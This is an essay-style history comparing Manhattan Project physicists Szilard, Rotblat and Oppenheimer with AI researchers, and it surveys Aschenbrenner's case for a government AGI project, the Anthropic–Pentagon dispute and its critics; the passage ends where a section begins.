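# Manhattan Project scientists as a model for the moral responsibility of AI researchers

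## What Szilard, Rotblat and Oppenheimer did, and how AI researchers came to read about them

The Manhattan Project was the secret US-led wartime programme, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs. Many people who work on advanced AI compare themselves to its physicists, and many of their critics make the same comparison. It comes up most often around the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The comparison raises the question of what people who build a dangerous technology owe to everyone else. Some conclude from the physicists' example that researchers have a duty to warn the state about such a technology and then build it before a rival does. Others see the example as a warning against racing, and against staying on after the reason for the race has gone. Still others think the two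 cases are too different to support either conclusion.

Most of these arguments use three men as examples. Leo Szilard alerted the American government to the possibility of an atomic bomb in 1939 and tried to stop its use in 1945. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project before it was finished. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, and went on advising the government until it revoked his security clearance in 1954.

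### Leo Szilard

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, left Germany for London in 1933, after Hitler took power. That September he read a newspaper report in which Ernest Rutherford, then the great authority on the nucleus, called useful atomic energy "moonshine". The historian Richard Rhodes, whose *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) is the best-known account of these events, told the podcaster Joseph Walker in *Richard Rhodes — The Making of the Atomic Bomb* that Rutherford and nearly everyone else imagined the nucleus as something like a cannonball and could not see how anyone would split it. Szilard had read a novel by H. G. Wells in which airmen throw atomic bombs over the side of a biplane. He thought of using the neutron, a particle with no electric charge that James Chadwick had discovered the year before. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reaction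 would double at every step, and a large enough lump could release its energy almost at once.

Szilard filed for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, though he did not know of any element that would sustain one. In 1936 he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, and within weeks physicists all over the world were repeating the experiment. Szilard, by then in New York, asked them to stop publishing. He wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris in February 1939, and persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, to hold back their results on the neutrons released by fission. Joliot-Curie's group published in *Nature* that spring anyway, and the Americans then published too. American journals did not adopt a voluntary ban until 1940. That year Szilard also persuaded Fermi to withhold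 a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons. This may have mattered, because German physicists had a less accurate figure and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. But in 1942 the disappearance of fission papers from American journals drew the attention of the Soviet physicist Georgi Flerov, who wrote to Stalin about it.

Meanwhile, in the summer of 1939, Szilard prepared a letter to President Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it because his name would get it read. They warned that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs, pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and asked for official contact with the physicists and help in speeding up their work. Leopold Aschenbrenner later drew on this part of Szilard's life in *Situational Awareness* (2024), his essay on the coming of advanced AI. The letter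 had a limited effect. Roosevelt set up a committee with a tiny budget, and the effort grew serious only after two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out in 1940 that a bomb would need pounds, not tons, of the rare isotope uranium-235.

By 1945 Szilard was at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where most of that year's organised dissent arose. Fear of a German bomb had been fading since 1943 (Byers 2002), and many of the scientists had begun to fear a post-war arms race instead. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, the physicist who oversaw the Chicago work, told his staff. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), a group under the physicist James Franck, including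 Szilard, then formed its own committee to study the question.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that its signatories had a duty to speak because for five years they had been "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware. They did not claim authority on national policy. Earlier scientists could disclaim responsibility for what others did with their discoveries, but the committee thought the scale of this discovery meant its members could not.

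Most of the report is about strategy. It argued that secrecy would not hold, because British, French and Russian physicists already knew the basic science. America could not corner the world's uranium either, and a larger stockpile would not protect its cities from a surprise attack. The committee expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The committee therefore proposed showing the weapon to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It did not rule out dropping the bomb on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved. The report also argued that if nobody could agree on international control, using the bomb early would only start the arms race sooner, and America would do better to keep quiet and lengthen its lead.

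Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime research, had already raised some of these concerns with the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. Their memorandum of September 1944, included in Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005), covered the limits of secrecy, the danger of an arms race and the need for international inspection. The Chicago committee linked these issues to how the world would first learn of the bomb. Franck carried the committee's report to Washington on 12 June, and on 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its decision, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. Army censors inked out some of the report's sentences.

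Compton then asked for a poll. Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, had his section chiefs show five options to their staff, who each put the number of their choice in an envelope. Daniels reported 150 votes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945).

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would most effectively bring a prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
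| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

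The vote took place on Thursday 12 July, four days before the first atomic bomb test, in New Mexico. Daniels's memorandum gives the date as Thursday 18 July, but the 18th was a Wednesday. About 250 people worked under Daniels, according to the bookseller Ptak (2008), so a large minority did not vote.

The poll is good evidence that few of these scientists wanted the bomb dropped with no further thought, but not that most of them opposed dropping it. The last four rows add up to 85% who wanted something short of full use first, and the first two add up to 61% who accepted some military use of the bomb in Japan. Both totals include the second option, a "military demonstration in Japan", which nobody defined. Compton, who had already advised the government that he saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use, passed the result on with a note that he too preferred the second option.

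Szilard had started his own petition. His draft of 3 July asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs altogether in the present phase of the war, and 59 people at the Metallurgical Laboratory signed it, according to the notes to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*. He sent copies to Los Alamos and to Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. In *Szilard petition, cover letter*, Szilard (1945) reminded his colleagues that Germans were widely condemned for failing to protest against the Nazis' immoral acts, and said that scientists on the project would have far less excuse for keeping silent. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer discouraged people from signing.

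Szilard softened the text to win more support. In the 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 co-signers asked that the United States not use atomic bombs unless it had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. If Japan did refuse, they wanted Truman himself to decide whether to use the bomb, in light of the moral responsibilities involved. They conceded that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare". They worried mainly about precedent, since the nation that first used the bomb might have to answer for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". The signers included Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, along with junior chemists, biologists and a technician.

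Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, held on to it until 1 August. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, according to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition* (1945). Groves had been looking for evidence against Szilard for weeks, and had written to Winston Churchill's science adviser for that purpose on 4 July (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*). The archives also hold lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published Szilard's text online, concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate.

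Historians disagree about how much of a decision Truman made to use the bomb, so it is unclear whether reading Szilard's petition would have changed anything. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin, whom Burr cites, think he made a real choice. Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that he would use the bomb, and Robert Norris writes that he decided only not to override existing plans. If Bernstein and Norris are right, a petition in mid-July came far too late to matter, whoever delivered it.

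### Joseph Rotblat

Rotblat was a Polish physicist who worked under Chadwick in Liverpool. He had left his wife in Poland, and the German invasion cut her off. He found the idea of using his knowledge to make an atomic bomb "abhorrent", according to the opening line of the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. He joined the project anyway because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one.

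Rotblat reached Los Alamos in early 1944. What we know of what happened next comes mostly from his essay "Leaving the bomb project", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1985. In *Rotblat Account*, a long extract from the essay, he describes a dinner at the Chadwicks' house that March at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat felt the remark was a betrayal of an ally. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, used to come to Rotblat's room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race he foresaw between East and West.

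Rotblat had doubted for some time that the Germans could build an atomic bomb first, given how long the Americans were taking. In remarks in the biographical essay *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he kept working because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had given up their bomb project long before. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

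When Rotblat sought to leave Los Alamos, its intelligence chief produced a thick file accusing him of being a Soviet spy who planned to parachute into Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could refute most of it from the dates, but he had broken a security rule by meeting an acquaintance in Santa Fe, which left him vulnerable. The security men let him go on condition that he told nobody why, and he and Chadwick agreed to say he was worried about his wife. His colleagues therefore did not hear his reasons when they might have swayed someone, and his departure had no effect on the project. Its influence came decades later. He moved his research into medical physics and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash in 1995.

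Much of the force of Rotblat's essay comes from its account of why the others stayed. He talked with them before he left and long afterwards, and concluded that the most common reason was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations would prove correct, and thought any debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some wanted to put off the debate until the end of the war, because the bomb might save American lives in the fight against Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped when the German threat did, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all of these people belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work. He had doubts about himself too, and wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

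Rotblat wrote his account forty years after the event and admitted that he no longer had Groves's exact words. In *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013), Underwood reports that papers in Rotblat's archive are inconsistent with parts of his story, and considers how the contradictions could have arisen. Groves gave some support to the account of the dinner when he testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis. The motives Rotblat assigns to other people have less support, because they are his own impressions of colleagues he had parted from and nobody surveyed those colleagues.

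### J. Robert Oppenheimer

Five days after Franck's committee finished its report, four senior physicists gave the Interim Committee the opposite advice. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, which Oppenheimer signed for all four, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) first urged the government to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and to invite their suggestions on how to cooperate. (Truman made only a vague remark to Stalin in July about a powerful new weapon.) They then reported that their colleagues disagreed about a demonstration, and advised against one: "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." In the last paragraph they wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power had raised.

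That paragraph fits poorly with the advice above it. It was fair to ask physicists whether any demonstration would end the war, since that was partly a technical question, but the panel had also just answered whether to bomb a city, which was not. It gave the answer its hosts had already settled on, then concluded that the rest was for others to decide. Franck's committee had made almost the same disclaimer, but concluded that people with rare knowledge and no special authority should press their case on those who had the authority.

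Oppenheimer's tone changed within days of Hiroshima. On 17 August he wrote to Stimson on the panel's behalf, and the archive page *Letter from J.R. Oppenheimer to Henry Stimson* (1945) introduces the letter as an expression of growing concern. The panel expected more powerful weapons to follow and saw no effective defence against them. In what reads clearly as political advice, the panel now wrote that the nation's safety could not rest mainly on its technical prowess and depended on making future wars impossible.

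Oppenheimer gave up the directorship in October, and on 2 November 1945 he spoke to the scientists at Los Alamos. He listed motives people had given for the work, including fear of a German bomb, the wish to shorten the war, curiosity and adventure, but said the underlying reason was an "organic necessity". He said scientists believe it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the greatest possible power to control it. Oppenheimer was justifying the work with something very like the curiosity that Rotblat would later list among the reasons people had failed to stop. He also told the scientists that they could not set aside their responsibility for what followed, and he argued for international control of atomic energy.

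In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet test, Oppenheimer chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission's committee of scientific advisers as it considered whether to back a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a weapon with no natural upper limit to its power. All eight members present advised against it. Oppenheimer and five others wrote that such a bomb might become a weapon of genocide and that the country should never produce it. Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. A year later Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would clearly work, and Oppenheimer dropped his opposition, a reversal that people who cite his 1949 position tend to leave out. He explained afterwards that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has succeeded.

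Oppenheimer's 1949 advice became part of the case against him in 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on his security clearance. The hearing covered his left-wing friendships of the 1930s, his false statements to wartime security officers and his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. In June the commissioners voted four to one to withhold the clearance, which ended his career as a government adviser. The Department of Energy voided the decision in 2022. In *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Rhodes saw no possibility that Oppenheimer had passed secrets to the Soviets. He thought Oppenheimer had lied to the security officers mainly to protect his brother Frank, a former Communist.

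### Rhodes's book and its AI readers

Patel, who hosts a podcast popular among AI researchers, published that conversation on 23 May 2023. When he asked Rhodes whether he knew that *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* had become a cult classic in AI, Rhodes said no. The book's following in AI was large enough for *WIRED* to run an article headlined "The AI Doomsday Bible Is a Book About the Atomic Bomb".

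Patel explained that the book appealed to AI researchers because it starts with a few scientific hints that only a handful of people take seriously, a pattern they thought they recognised. They had scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as they get bigger, and they could extend the curve to something like human intelligence. He said they must have thought they were at about page 400 of the book.

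Patel drew most of the parallels himself. He cast Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, as "basically" the Szilard of AI, someone who saw early what scaling up would lead to. He mistakenly called ImageNet a neural network. It is a collection of labelled photographs, and the network he had in mind is AlexNet, which Sutskever built with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton in 2012. Sutskever resembles Szilard in having believed early in something that others doubted, but Szilard began by hiding his idea, while the AlexNet team published theirs.

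Rhodes thought the invention of the bomb was "essentially inevitable", with or without the war. Once physicists had worked out how much energy fission releases, every country with the necessary industry began to think about a weapon. He added that without the war the bomb would perhaps have come more slowly. He meant only that somebody would build one. When it came, who had it first and whether anyone dropped it on a city were still open, and Szilard, Rotblat and Franck's committee tried to influence those things.

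Patel also asked how many of the scientists Rhodes had interviewed regretted their work. Rhodes answered that they had come so far that they no longer thought in those terms. They regretted what governments had done with their work, and most had spent the years since the war trying to reduce or abolish nuclear weapons. They did not talk much about personal guilt. Rhodes was describing men he met decades later, after long careers, so his answer is weak evidence of what they felt in 1945. He also gave a motive missing from Rotblat's list. Oppenheimer used to tell recruits that the work would certainly end this war and might end all war, and Bohr brought to Los Alamos the hope that a weapon so terrible would make large wars impossible.

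Rhodes mistakenly told Patel that Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in May 1945, on hearing of Germany's defeat. By Rotblat's own account, he sailed in December 1944, more than four months before the German surrender. The difference matters to anyone who takes Rotblat as a model, because he quit while the war was still going on, as soon as he learned that Germany had no bomb.

Rhodes said little about AI. He expected it to be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy" and favoured legal limits, which he said had had some success with the bomb. He repeatedly raised unintended consequences, saying that the governments that built the bomb expected it to add to their power, but it ended up limiting how they could use war. Asked why some physicists had forecast so much better than others, he suggested that scientists care about their immediate work and may not be the best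 people to look ahead.

The book kept gaining readers. The LessWrong post *Notes on Dark Sun* connects its popularity with Aschenbrenner's essay, and recommends Rhodes's sequel on the hydrogen bomb as the closer match to the present because it covers a race against a communist rival and the leaking of secrets. In *Notes on nukes, IR, and AI from Arsenals of Folly*, a writer who works on AI governance understood why developers enjoy the science and engineering, but found the last chapters the most powerful, where scientists and officials begin to grapple with what the weapon means for world politics.

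Readers of this history disagree about how much the physicists could have done. In *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita searched Rhodes's book for the reasons people kept building something they knew could wipe out humanity, and found them "eerily similar" to those of AI developers today. He concludes that if superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work, is feasible, someone will very probably build it. Two weeks later, *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argued that the Manhattan Project shows scientists have considerable influence and agency, and therefore a profound moral and political responsibility.

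## The view that builders should warn the government and build first

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for this view in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page essay on the coming decade. He had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says this was because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company saw as a leak. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he then founded an investment fund for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people). This does not make his expectations wrong, but he stood to gain if other investors came to share them.

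In his introduction, Aschenbrenner claims that only a few hundred people understand what is coming, mainly in San Francisco or at the AI labs. He writes that they might be a footnote, or they might "go down in history like Szilard and Oppenheimer and Teller". Those three make an odd set of models, because they had little in common after the war except their influence on governments. Szilard had tried to stop the use of the bomb, Oppenheimer opposed the hydrogen bomb until it looked feasible, and Teller campaigned for the hydrogen bomb and testified against Oppenheimer in 1954.

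### How early warnings lead to a government project

The main argument is in the chapter *IV. The Project*. The Project is Aschenbrenner's name for a government-led AGI programme he expects the United States to have by 2027 or 2028. He thinks it will come about much as the Manhattan Project did.

At first only a few people see what is possible. Szilard was one of them in 1939, and other physicists mocked his appeals for secrecy. Officials then waste time. After Einstein's letter, Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, about $135,000 in today's money, and waited months for it. Szilard believed that the authorities' sluggishness cost the project at least a year. The American uranium committee also ignored a British report on the feasibility of a bomb for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. (Aschenbrenner dates the British conclusion to March 1941, but the British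 committee finished its report that July.)

Experiments convinced physicists who had doubted that an atomic bomb was possible, and once most physicists believed in it, the government did too. He expects accumulating evidence to have the same effect as AI models grow. At some point, he predicts, a frightening demonstration, perhaps a model that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself, will lead Washington to ask whether it needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. His other precedent is Covid. In late February 2020 almost nobody in authority took the virus seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars.

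Then the state takes over. The leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, Congress pays for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He thinks this could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government, rather than nationalisation. Neither Congress nor the Vice President knew about the Manhattan Project, so he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials this time.

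He wants the state in charge partly because he doubts that any private company could keep Chinese intelligence from stealing its models. He also thinks that a chief executive in sole control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He argues that courts, elections and military norms have long restrained governments, whereas the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested".

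For people who worry about AI, the strongest argument for this view is that a long lead over China would leave time for safety work. With a lead of only two months, the United States would have to rush through the most dangerous stage of development. With two years, it could use part of the lead to make the systems safe, and then offer its rivals a share of the benefits in return for limits on their own programmes. A single lab cannot do this, because if it slows down alone, it falls behind the next one. Someone who cares mainly about safety could therefore want the American labs to merge and to be far ahead. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government project would handle these decisions well, but he thinks competing startups would handle them worse.

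### What this asks of researchers

The essay implies several duties. The most obvious is to warn of the danger, as Szilard did, before most people are ready to listen.

On this view, builders should also guard secrets. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner wanted the labs to protect both their model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a finished model) and their research ideas. He complained that thousands of people had access to the most important ideas and that some of them talked at parties. He relied heavily on the example of Fermi's unpublished graphite measurement, which he thought had "ultimately doomed" the German bomb by leaving a German error uncorrected. That gives one measurement too much weight, since Germany never gave its project anything like the American resources, but the argument for secrecy doesn't depend on it. A security measure that slows a lab by 10% may hurt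 it against its competitors, but the country is still better off if every lab adopts it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from the labs and national security officials, who are working on a technical plan for defending AI against attacks by states.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to their findings about weaknesses in cryptography, a recent parallel to Szilard's campaign. Szilard had to persuade rivals in other countries to keep quiet, and he failed with Joliot-Curie. The companies could restrict access to their own results without persuading rivals, at least until somebody else finds the same weaknesses.

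Aschenbrenner also says that American labs "have a duty to work with the intelligence community and the military". He expects researchers to accept a public chain of command. They would undergo extreme vetting, work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, and have less freedom to leave. Rotblat could leave Los Alamos only by agreeing to hide his reasons, and a researcher might find it even harder to leave The Project.

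People inside such a project would need some way to object. Szilard used official channels in 1945, but Groves delayed his petition until it was too late. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes formal ways to dissent, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and emergency pauses that either technical staff or their leaders could trigger. Aschenbrenner admits that hardly anyone has worked out what the checks and balances on The Project should be.

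He insists twice that his main claim is "descriptive", a prediction of what the government will do whether anyone likes it or not, but in the same chapter he also argues for The Project. He calls it the only sane option, argues that an earlier start would be better than a later one, and tells those asked to join that it will be "our duty to serve the free world". *Notes on Dark Sun* fairly describes the essay as a "prediction / promotion" of a new Manhattan Project.

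Someone could accept Aschenbrenner's prediction that the state will take over AGI and still reject the duties he attaches to it. He connects the two by treating the takeover as inevitable, which would leave people able to influence only its timing, allies and competence. If he is right, a conscientious researcher has a strong reason to join and try to make the project a good one. Otherwise, the researcher also has to ask whether the takeover should happen at all. The essay spends very little time on that question and dismisses calls for an indefinite pause as "clearly not the way".

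In the last chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner places responsibility on the few hundred people who already understand the situation because of what they know, much as Franck's committee did in 1945. As a child, he writes, one imagines that heroic scientists and calm leaders will step in when things get serious, but "there is no crack team coming to handle this". There are only these few hundred people, and he hopes they will take it as "a solemn call to duty". He also thinks their responsibility is temporary, since someday "it will be out of our hands".

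These chapters focus on Szilard in 1939 and 1940, when he warned the government and kept secrets from the Germans. By 1945 he thought the same government was about to misuse what he had helped to build, and the essay offers little to a researcher in that position.

### Who decides how the technology is used

One answer is that the people who build a technology should leave decisions about its use to elected leaders. Erik Torenberg defends a version of this view with a thought experiment in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026). He works at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, so his employer has a financial interest in how the government treats those companies.

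He asks the reader to imagine being President Truman in mid-1945, with an invasion of Japan ahead. Oppenheimer calls. In this version of history, he runs the McBombalds Corporation, a venture-backed maker of fast food and weapons that has two atomic bombs in stock. Truman wants to buy them, but Oppenheimer replies that his board is not comfortable with using them on cities. The company will either demonstrate a bomb somewhere uninhabited or ship one with a kill switch that disarms it near a population centre. It will also keep its own arsenal, on which it can turn the kill switch off.

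Torenberg thinks that nobody should want to live in that world, and that we already do if AI is as dangerous as Anthropic believes. He argues that people who object to military use of AI have to explain why somebody else deserves the power instead, though he does not claim that the American government always uses weapons well. A president answers to voters, unlike a company's board. Even someone who trusts Anthropic's current leaders might not want every future weapons maker to have the same right to set conditions.

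His fictional Oppenheimer makes roughly the proposal that Franck's committee made, and the real Oppenheimer advised against it. Torenberg is right that a company owning the technology has a different kind of power from anything the physicists had, because it can bargain with the government. Franck and his colleagues had no bombs to withhold, so they could only argue, and the government could ignore them.

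Torenberg was writing about a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. Most of the known facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company had a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude's use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

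On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

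Amodei had given a technical reason and a legal one. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, based on its own training and testing, and a mistake there could be grave. He told the Pentagon that this judgment came from knowing how the models fail, not from second-guessing its military expertise. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

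The technical reason is easier to defend. An engineer who knows that a product will fail in some use should say so, and may decline to supply it for that use. The legal reason goes further, because it involves a company disagreeing with the government about what the law should protect. It also challenges Aschenbrenner's argument. He trusts a public chain of command because laws and courts have restrained governments for centuries, but Amodei argued that the law has not caught up on surveillance. Both reasons imply that the builder remains responsible for uses it has good grounds to think will go wrong, even after it hands the technology over, but neither implies that it should control every use.

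The thought experiment fits this dispute badly in two ways. First, Anthropic had no kill switch. The California district court found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, that it could not enforce them technically, and that it could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Second, the Pentagon had other suppliers, as Hegseth pointed out, whereas Truman in the story has none. A company has little veto power if its competitors accept the terms it declines. The story does fit in one respect, since Anthropic keeps its own copies of its models and can use them as it likes.

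Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If that is true, the dispute was more about who had the right to rule out these uses than about whether the military should pursue them. Joel Thayer defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the military cannot depend on a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

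The courts have split. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, but wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises the majority's view that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had made much the same technical argument, that nobody can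 fully predict what Claude will do.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought in November that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google have filed a brief supporting the company, and Dwarkesh Patel joined another. The judges are deciding what the government may do to a company that refuses its terms, not whether Anthropic was right to refuse them.

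### Whether a government project is inevitable

Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepts most of Aschenbrenner's premises, including that AGI is coming and will be essential to military power, but denies that a government takeover follows. Electricity is also essential to military power, since factories need it to make every tank and missile, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for it. Steel, explosives and computing have similar histories. In each case the state mostly buys from an open industry and keeps only the last few steps of weapons production secret, because a rival with plenty of electricity still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers.

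On this account nuclear weapons are the exception, and the disagreement is about what AGI will be like. Tabarrok agrees that governments will fight to control AGI if it is a single system that can carry out any task on command. He expects something closer to "intelligence on tap", which becomes militarily useful only when someone combines it with secret data and specialised tools. His evidence was that in 2024 models needed a lot of added software to do real work. That evidence is now weaker, because the labs sell capable agents themselves. Aschenbrenner's case is also helped by a difference between AI and electricity, since a spy could copy a finished model as a file but could not steal a power grid.

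Some of the essay's early critics worried instead that the forecast could help bring about the race it describes. Political scientists call it securitisation when people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival, so that measures they would normally reject begin to look necessary. For Aschenbrenner, the threat is mainly that China will get superintelligence first. If American officials believe him, they will speed up, Chinese officials will see them doing it, and both will have more reason to be afraid. It is also hard to give up some of a lead to work on safety once everyone involved thinks that national survival depends on keeping it. And if superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, as he suggests, a rival that expected to lose the race would have a reason to attack before it ended.

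This criticism is strongest against his claim to be merely describing, since a forecaster who addresses the people able to fulfil the forecast is partly giving advice. It is harder to say how much the essay changed. In November 2024, five months after it appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI. The timing suggests influence but does not prove it, since the commission's job is to monitor risks from China and it might have recommended the programme anyway. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) discusses the proposal and also supports American leadership in AGI, but argues that the Manhattan Project was too narrowly focused to copy and that the Apollo programme is a better model. The US Department of Energy has also called for a "new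 Manhattan Project" on AI. *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, published by Common Dreams, objects to this call and treats the original project as a warning about what happens when the state conscripts science.

*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, August 2024) questioned the assumptions behind AGI by 2027. AI has advanced quickly since then, and the forecast's technical side has held up better than its political side. As of early December 2026, the United States has not merged its AI labs into a national project, and they still compete as separate companies. The government and the labs have looser arrangements instead. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. In September the White House and AI companies agreed on voluntary commitments, and Reuters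 reported in December that six companies had promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The government has sometimes pushed harder. *Lawfare* reported in October that the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

Aschenbrenner put "voluntarily" in quotation marks when he predicted how the labs would merge, so he would probably recognise this kind of pressure. His forecast runs to 2028, so it has not failed. But he asked researchers to accept a public chain of command over building AGI, and so far none exists.

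## The view that the physicists are a warning against racing and staying on

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build AGI quickly because he fears China will build it first. The physicists had the same fear about Germany, which turned out not to be building a bomb. Two years before *Situational Awareness*, Haydn Belfield, who worked on catastrophic risks at Cambridge, warned in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) that AI researchers could repeat the physicists' mistake. He was writing for machine-learning researchers who know little history. He relied mainly on Rhodes's book and on *The Doomsday Machine* by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning around 1960 and later leaked the Pentagon Papers.

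### Two mistaken races

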